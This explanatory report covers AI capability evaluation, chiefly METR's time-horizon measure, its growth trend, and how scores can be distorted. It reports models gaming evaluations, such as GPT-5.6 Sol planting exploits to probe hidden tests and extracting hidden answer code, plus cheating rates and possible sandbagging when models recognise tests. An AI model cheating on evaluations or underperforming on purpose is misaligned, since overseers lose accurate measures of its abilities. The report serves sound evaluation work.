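| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so values from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the Mythos model's 80% horizon at about four hours. The June result for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how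 METR scored cheating.

These values have grown roughly exponentially. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. With the January 2026 suite, METR found that the doubling time depends strongly on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
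|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

This explains why news reports disagree. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months, while Newsroom America later put it at four. METR has published figures close to both, for different periods. The choice of rate affects planning. If a developer has a model with a four-hour horizon and expects to release a successor eight months later, the three rates imply horizons of about nine, 14 and 26 hours for the successor.

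The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite contains too many tasks that happen to be easy for AI agents, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the ratio between models changes less. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a consistent error in those times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. An untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the growth rate itself wrong.

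The exponential pattern is a finding rather than an assumption of the method, since, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, models' release dates are not used to calculate their horizons. The pattern could still change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024, but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They cannot keep multiplying that spending once it makes up a large part of their computing budget.

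### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's tracker, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write the code in one go. Developers sometimes advertise running times instead. In late 2025, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a chat application like Slack. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's new model that autumn, at about two hours. The two figures are compatible because the 30 hours is how long one project ran and doesn't include a success rate.

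A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

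An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of an employee's work. The most consequential misreading of the horizon is to treat it as the share of a job that AI can automate. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR's tasks come from only a few fields. The people METR timed were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes an outsider eight hours might take someone who knows the software between 27 minutes and an hour and a half.

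A horizon also provides little information about near-perfect reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The first models it measured had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter. An assessor who needs to know whether an agent will almost never fail has to test that directly.

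### Agents in everyday work

Records of how long people leave agents unattended reflect how much freedom users give the agents, so they are a poor measure of ability. But they help an assessor judge how much an agent could do before anyone noticed a problem, which the time horizon does not measure.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing per day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These sums show that researchers rely heavily on agents, but not how often the agents succeed. OpenAI separately estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

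OpenAI's agents were slightly below 50% on tasks of two to four hours, five months after METR's chart had gone past 16 hours. Much of this apparent conflict may come from whose time each organisation counts. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, dividing 16 contractor hours by METR's ratio of between five and 18 gives 53 minutes to 3.2 hours, which is roughly in line with OpenAI's result. The ratio comes from a small set of repairs, so this is only a rough check.

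Naam considers the conflict much more serious. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The METR-style horizons he projects from a general index of AI capability are 41 and 33 times as long. Familiarity with the code alone could not explain gaps that large. But his comparison is stronger evidence against the projections than against METR's measurements. The four-hour figure for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's and 27 times Google's, although the companies were probably using newer models by then, which would make the true gap wider.

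Figures from real work are better for judging how much agents speed up an experienced research team, but METR's horizon may be more accurate for an attacker in an unfamiliar network, who also starts without inside knowledge.

### Whether publishing the scores speeds up AI development

Some people who work on AI safety object that general autonomy scores make the problem worse because investors can use the chart to justify putting more money into AI. In January 2026, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's work and described the performance of long-running agents as the exponential curve to bet on. Nguyen and Fithian also presume that the chart has convinced many people of AI's future returns.

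The critics compare the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a target because any company that fell behind it would lose business, and this helped make the prediction come true. The critics also argue that the public gains little from the chart, since people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do. They would prefer evaluations that encourage developers to build safer systems, such as tests of how easily people can monitor an agent.

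Defenders of the chart reply that it cannot have caused the growth it shows, because METR published it in March 2025 and the trend had been under way since 2019. This holds for the years before publication, but the chart could still have attracted money afterwards.

A stronger reply is that the chart has also helped people who want to slow AI down. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped build support for a slowdown before the subject became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. They also cite a comparison of the chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped shape climate policy.

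Nobody has measured either effect, so the net result is unknown. The objection applies mainly to publication, since an assessor can give a horizon to a company's board or a regulator without publishing it. However, secrecy makes findings harder for outsiders to check. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the reasoning behind a central estimate in the public report. According to 80,000 Hours, METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment far more than it would have liked. Developers will have their own internal measurements whether or not METR publishes anything, so outsiders would lose the most if public scores disappeared.

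## Checking whether a score can be believed

A score can be too high because the system cheated, or too low because a task was broken or the system refused to do it. An assessor can start with the records of individual runs, which show how the system passed a task or what went wrong when it failed. The assessor can then check the whole set of tasks, the conditions in which the system worked, and whether it was trying to do well.

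### Cheating among the passes

When an agent cheats successfully, an automatic scorer records an ordinary pass. The record of the run contains signs of the cheating, such as the agent opening files it did not need or giving a correct answer without doing the work. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

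Another AI model can search for such behaviour in more runs than people have time to read. In November 2025, METR used GPT-5 to check 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them as cheating. The same monitor caught 95% of cases in a collection of known cheating by other models. METR marked the 14 confirmed runs, about 4% of the total, as failures. This cut the 50% horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

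How METR counted cheating made a much larger difference for Sol. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. When METR dropped the cheating runs, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Strong agents score almost the same on short tasks. Suppose two agents have horizons of 10 and 70 hours, and success falls with task length as in the earlier worked example (β = 0.83). Their chances of completing a half-hour task are 92% and 98%, while their chances of completing a 16-hour task are 40% and 77%. Without the long tasks, a tester has to infer the horizon mostly from small differences on tasks that both agents nearly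 always pass.

Dropping runs in which the agent cheated can also bias the estimate upwards. If an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the dropped runs would otherwise have been failures.

The standard rule instead biases the estimate downward, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks by permitted means if it had not cheated. A low estimate is not a cautious one for someone assessing danger. The 11.3-hour figure is also not a firm minimum, because it would be too high if METR missed any cheating.

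METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. This was reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and the trend would be a poor guide if Sol departed from it. It would be better to repair the tasks and rerun them with clearer rules. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

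Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because some cheat much more than others. On CheatBench, the Center's test of this behaviour, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% and Grok's was 78%. If those rates carried over to another test and the monitor missed 5% of cheating, about 0.6% of Opus 5.5's runs would contain undetected cheating, compared with 3.9% of Grok's. The rates will differ from test to test, so an assessor should measure them on the test being used.

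### Faulty tasks among the failures

A task may be impossible because its instructions are ambiguous or it requires a tool the agent does not have. One sign of this is that an agent followed the instructions and still failed. Another is that every strong model fails the task but passes similar tasks, both those that look easier and those that look harder.

When METR read failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the model's horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had led METR to underestimate both models without changing the ratio between their horizons.

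METR warned that this check is highly biased because it looked only at failures. Removing unfair failures but leaving undeserved passes can only raise the score. An assessor should therefore read a sample of passes with the same care, even where no monitor has flagged them. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it corrected or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors.

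Faulty short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon instead of lowering it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. An assessor who finds a broken task therefore has to refit the curve to learn whether the task raised or lowered the horizon.

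Several reasonable corrections can together change a score substantially. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating counted as success and the seven tasks removed, the horizon came to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice METR's headline figure. Readers given only one of these numbers can't tell how much it depended on the tester's choices.

### A test that has become too easy

A test can measure a strong agent only if it includes tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. A test is saturated when strong systems fail too few tasks for it to tell them apart. On a time-horizon test, the clearest sign of saturation is a confidence interval with a very high upper end. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not put a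 useful upper limit on its ability.

A tester can look for saturation before a model reaches the limit. METR estimated the longest horizon its task suite could legitimately measure by scoring a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite agent's horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was well below 10 hours, so METR concluded that the suite was not yet saturated.

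The composite overstates the agents' ability, because it uses whichever agent was luckiest on each task and may include runs with cheating. Its score is still useful as a warning level, because a few more passes could make a new model's estimated horizon jump if the model gets close to that score.

METR also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each, and had people score the results. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had. Two projects are too few to estimate a horizon, but the results are direct evidence that the model still failed at much longer work.

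Adding tasks postpones the problem. By February 2026, METR described even its enlarged suite, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours, as nearly saturated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that, on the suite METR extended in November, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. Longer and more open-ended work is also harder to score. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without a checkable answer to remain difficult to establish.

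Risk-focused question sets can saturate too, and on some of them every new model beats the experts. When scores are nearly perfect, testers should move to harder questions or more realistic work.

### A score that depends on the choice of tasks

An assessor can remove or replace some tasks and see how much the score changes. METR's change of suite in January 2026 was a large test of this kind. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, with a smaller part due to new testing software.

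The confidence intervals for GPT-5's time horizon, 68 to 281 minutes on the old task suite and 117 to 480 on the new one, overlap widely, so the new result does not contradict the old one. But a rule that required extra safeguards at three hours would have applied to GPT-5 under the new suite and not under the old one. METR acknowledged that it had updated the task pool without rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

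*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, argues that people concluded far too much from very few tasks. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours, and METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in hacking, which would make the low score partly a result of company policy. This is untested, but the possibility is a reason for assessors to check which subjects dominate the tasks that most affect a model's score.

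The post also points out that the task descriptions are public. A developer could train a model on similar problems and raise its horizon without a comparable gain on other tasks. This could happen by accident, because developers already prioritize cybersecurity and machine learning.

A METR employee replied in the comments that the exponential trend does not depend on METR's choice of curve. A reader who estimated horizons from nearby tasks alone found a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals. The objection about the number and subjects of the tasks is stronger, and one of the main researchers behind the original study agreed that it was among the top reasons people overrate the measure.

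METR later published that researcher's account of the method's limits. He had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead. METR mostly builds tasks that current models fail but may manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. The subject of the tasks matters even more, since horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when METR applied the method to operating a computer by sight than when it applied it to software. He still stood by the long-run growth rate, which the study was mainly meant to measure.

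The human times attached to the tasks also need checking. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One correction for this lowered those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

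If this correction and ErnestScribbler's upward adjustment of 28% to 47% for failed human attempts were both right and could simply be multiplied, they would roughly cancel, leaving 90% to 103% of the original figure. Nobody has tested them together, so the possible cancellation is no reason to ignore either. Witkin makes a more basic complaint in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Better statistics cannot fix that, so METR would have to time more people from outside its own circle.

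### Tasks the system may have seen before

A system that has seen a task or its answer in training may pass without having the ability the task is meant to measure. A much better result on public tasks than on private ones may be a sign of this. About 15% of METR's January 2026 suite is public. Leaving out those tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

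METR found a plausible innocent explanation for this suspicious difference. It came almost entirely from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, all of which are public, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at such problems in general. Anthropic also said it had not trained on the public tasks, though METR could not verify this from the scores. Whatever the cause, a handful of tasks accounted for almost five hours of the horizon, so an assessor should report the result with and without them.

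### Refusals, budgets and scaffolds

Poor elicitation makes a system look weaker than it is. In risk-focused tests, refusals are the most obvious cause. Suppose a model could answer 90% of the biology questions in a test correctly but refuses two-thirds of them, about the rate at which Sol refused SecureBio's high-risk prompts. If the refusals fall evenly across the questions and the tester marks them as wrong, the model scores 30%. That score may describe what an ordinary user would get, but it badly understates what someone could get by evading the safeguards.

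The remedy is to test a version without safeguards as well as the version users will get. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version. It also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Testers without such access should count refusals separately rather than treat them as a lack of knowledge.

Refusals are less of a problem for most general autonomy tests, because tasks such as fixing a bug are rarely objectionable. It matters more whether the agent has a large enough computing budget to finish a long task. Testers usually set this budget as a maximum number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If many runs end at the limit, or the success rate is still rising there, the budget is probably too small. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget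 up to then, and found only modest gains beyond five million, so more tokens alone were unlikely to raise the score much.

The scaffold can make a larger difference. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was below an hour in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's. The comparison is rough because the task sets were not identical, but it shows that a model does not always perform best in its developer's own product. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work.

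When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect, some models' estimates rose and others fell. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is due to chance, although o3's success rate was significantly higher in Vivaria. On the new tasks, o3 scored almost the same in both. Trying at least two scaffolds is an easy way to find out whether a low score is due to the model or the software around it.

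Testers also depend on what the developer tells them. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. Eight days into the two-week evaluation, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the model and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR did so for its main results. An outside tester might not have found the bug alone, so any evaluation should include a written request to the developer for known faults and better settings.

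### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might also do badly on purpose (sandbagging). A high score achieved without cheating is still good evidence of ability, but a low score is ambiguous because the system may have been unable to do the task or may have underperformed on purpose.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but much less evidence that they hide their ability during them. METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily identify METR's tasks as tests, and Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment while it worked. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in a limited sample of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found none. An AI monitor flagged seven of 51 runs, but people who read them judged all seven to be false alarms.

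How much a clean result should reassure an assessor depends on how reliably the monitor detects sandbagging. METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a system sandbagged in a run. If the review catches 79% of real cases and raises no false alarms, a clean review lowers that chance to 2.3%. If it catches only 30%, because the system's real reasoning is less obvious than the artificial examples, the chance falls only to 7.2%.

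Training can weaken this check. A developer that penalises a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning may teach the model to leave them out, so METR asked OpenAI whether it had done this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it had not directly pressured the model to hide such reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), similar assurances for GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in its results. That confidence depends on OpenAI answering truthfully and knowing what its training did.

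An assessor can also compare the low score with the developer's forecasts and with results from tests that look different. A model that scores far below its predecessors on dangerous tasks while improving on similar harmless ones deserves further investigation. If the results agree, selective underperformance is less likely, but the model could still be underperforming slightly on everything. Selective underperformance is probably a bigger problem for risk-focused tests, because a model can more easily recognize the purpose of a question about a dangerous pathogen than that of a request to repair software.

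How much an error matters for a claim depends on whether it raises or lowers the score. Someone who argues that a system is too weak to be dangerous should first look for faults that lower the score, while someone who argues that it has crossed a capability threshold should first look for faults that raise it.

| Fault | Direction of error | Kind of test it affects more |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected cheating | Too high | General autonomy |
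| Dropping runs with cheating | Often too high, and much less certain | General autonomy |
| Faulty tasks | Usually too low, but failures on very short tasks can raise the 50% horizon | General autonomy |
| Saturation | Hides differences between strong systems, and can make a horizon far too high or too low | Both |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Either way | General autonomy, because one score stands for many kinds of work |
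| Errors in human times | Either way | General autonomy |
| Answers seen in training | Too high | Both, where the tasks are public |
| Refusals counted as inability | Too low | Risk-focused |
| Small budget or poor scaffold | Too low | General autonomy |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Probably risk-focused |

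## How far a general score predicts a specific danger

Risk-focused tests are slow and expensive, so an assessor who already has a model's general score needs to know how much more they would learn from running them. If the general score perfectly predicted the result of a biology test, nobody would need to run that test.

The correlation r between the two scores gives a rough answer. It shows how closely an assessor could guess one score from the other:

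typical error of the guess = spread of hazard scores × √(1 − r²)

A hazard test can add a lot of information even when its scores are closely related to general scores. Suppose models' scores on a hazard test have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the correlation (r) between the general score and the hazard score is 0.5, predicting the hazard score from the general score gives a typical error of 8.7 points. If r is 0.9, the error is still 4.4 points. Reducing it to one point would require a correlation of 0.995.

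### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and driving. It mostly uses published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark reported only an overall percentage, the paper assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's software tasks, then finds the horizon that would produce that percentage. This can cause large errors, so the results for single benchmarks are rough.

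| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Not comparable with the others | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

(METR's announcement of the study gave a range of 2.5 to 17 months for the doubling times, so the slowest figure depends on the version.)

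If software horizons are about 100 minutes, computer-use horizons are between 1 and 2.5 minutes. Inaccurate clicking may explain much of this gap. In a sample of failures on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. A danger that depended on accurate clicking would have been much further away than the software score suggested.

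Growth rates also matter, because a general score based on one field would soon be a very poor guide to another whose horizon grows much more slowly. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months becomes 32 times as long, while one that doubles every 20 months becomes only twice as long.

In some fields, task length barely predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but video length is the wrong measure of difficulty because a question about a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short clip. METR excluded a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

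None of the nine benchmarks measured a dangerous ability. METR's list of possible future experiments includes tests of exploiting software flaws and answering questions about laboratory protocols. The study is good evidence that ability varies between fields, but only indirect evidence about weapons.

Later work supports the main finding. *Think Fast* (June 2026), which tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, covered a wider range of subjects than METR's software suite. It found that growth rates differed between fields, although the estimates were noisy. For the median combination of model and benchmark, doubling the time a human needs multiplied the odds of failure by about 2.8. On some benchmarks, task length made almost no difference, so the fitted horizon was mostly noise. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted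 horizons to a collection of mathematical programming problems, recommends treating them as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants of a model.

The differences are even larger for physical work. One of the main researchers behind the original study estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the time a human takes is the best measure of difficulty for physical tasks.

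### Combining many benchmarks into one index

An index that covers many subjects should be less affected by the quirks of any one of them. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one score.

Few models have taken all the benchmarks, so Epoch links them through the models they share. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a newer one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a statistical model that places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve like the one METR uses:

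expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch set the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 20-point gain would mean a horizon 16 times as long.

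One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and correlations were almost as high between categories as within them. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, even the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best separated the models accounted for only about half of the variation between them.

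A second, much weaker pattern distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. Two models can therefore have the same index value but different strengths, some of which may matter for a particular danger.

### Hazard tests and general ability

In 2024, hazard tests appeared to follow general ability very closely. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected results from dozens of models, combined ordinary benchmarks into a general score, and measured how closely it matched the models' ranking on tests described as measuring safety. About half of those tests largely tracked general ability. They warned that a developer could train a more capable model and present its higher scores on such tests as progress on safety.

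The results most relevant to danger come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. More capable models tended to know more about all three. The rank correlations with general ability were −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, which are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring so that a higher number meant a safer model.

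The general score predicted behaviour much less well than it predicted hazardous knowledge. Resistance to several kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 with general ability, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak.

These models ranged in size from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a combination of eight networks with 22 billion each. Biological knowledge was even more closely related to the amount of computing used in training (−0.91) than to the general score. Much of the correlation could therefore come from comparing very small models, which know little about anything, with very large ones, but an assessor at a leading developer usually has to compare large models with each other.

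### Why two rising scores correlate

Release dates create the same problem. If two scores both rise every year, they will correlate even when neither provides any information about the other among models of the same age. Suppose developers release four models a year, with these invented scores for general ability and hazardous knowledge:

| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
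| 2024 | 25 general, 15 hazard | 25 general, 25 hazard | 35 general, 15 hazard | 35 general, 25 hazard |
| 2025 | 45 general, 35 hazard | 45 general, 45 hazard | 55 general, 35 hazard | 55 general, 45 hazard |
| 2026 | 65 general, 55 hazard | 65 general, 65 hazard | 75 general, 55 hazard | 75 general, 65 hazard |

The correlation between general and hazard scores is 0.91 across all 12 models but zero within any single year. Among the 2026 models, for example, the two with a general score of 65 have hazard scores of 55 and 65, and so do the two with a general score of 75.

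The high correlation arises entirely because the two scores' yearly averages rise together. Each score has a variance of 291.7, of which 266.7 comes from differences between those averages, so the correlation is 266.7 divided by 291.7, or about 0.91.

An assessor almost always knows a model's release date. For a 2026 model in this example, the general score adds nothing to the date, and only the hazard test can distinguish the two kinds of model. If the date were unknown, the general score would be very informative, because a score of 70 would suggest that the model came from 2026.

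Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

### What remains after removing the date

Real models are not as extreme as the invented ones. Researchers can check this by subtracting the score they would expect from a model's release date and seeing whether the remaining differences are still correlated across benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The main common pattern accounted for 90% of the variation before the adjustment and 77% after it.

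Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a larger test on 96 versions of models with scores on 12 benchmarks. Before the adjustment, the leading common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Removing the effect of release date cut this by 14.9 percentage points, to just under 60%. Both studies suggest that some of the apparent general ability is a time trend but that most of it is not. (A single factor also explained 75% of the variation in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models but did not settle how much was due to date.)

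Adjusting for model size also weakens the pattern. Zhu recounts that when Kearns made this adjustment in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This means the share of variation in one score that another accounts for fell from about 41% to about 23%.

These adjustments can overcorrect. Newer models really are better, so removing the effect of release date also removes some of that progress. Models released around the same time may also have such similar scores that random error hides a real relationship. Assessors should look at the correlation both before and after adjustment. The unadjusted correlation is more useful for forecasting the next generation, and the adjusted one for judging how much information a hazard test adds about an existing model.

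Zhu's other result bears more directly on whether specialised tests are redundant. Three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the calculation better than one factor did. This is some evidence that the benchmarks measure more than general ability, although the four of the 12 that measured paid professional work or tool use did not form a separate factor. The gain was small, with the error falling by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. It reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. None of the 12 benchmarks was a hazard test, but the result shows why an assessor shouldn't drop a test merely because it belongs to the same broad factor as the others.

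### Hazard results since 2024

Newer hazard results suggest that how closely hazard scores follow general ability depends on what the test measures. Knowledge follows it most closely. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and found that hazardous knowledge rose with each generation in every developer's model family. But models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent attempts to get harmful answers. Knowledge, resistance and the usefulness of the harmful answers were only weakly to moderately correlated, so a knowledge score cannot replace measurements of the other two.

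Even hazardous knowledge can differ between models of similar general ability. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a model built for programming with three openly available models that its developers considered similarly capable:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
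| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% |

The chemistry scores differ by up to 12 points, and the two lowest belong to the models specialised in code. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between the top and bottom models is unlikely to be due to chance.

Practical skill does not always increase with knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a higher score on the chemistry questions does not by itself show that a model can make chemical weapons. In a clearer example from cybersecurity, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) found that Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro, a less capable Amazon model, on knowledge of the subject but did no better on practical hacking challenges. An assessor who relied on the general score or the knowledge test would have wrongly expected Nova Premier to do better on those challenges.

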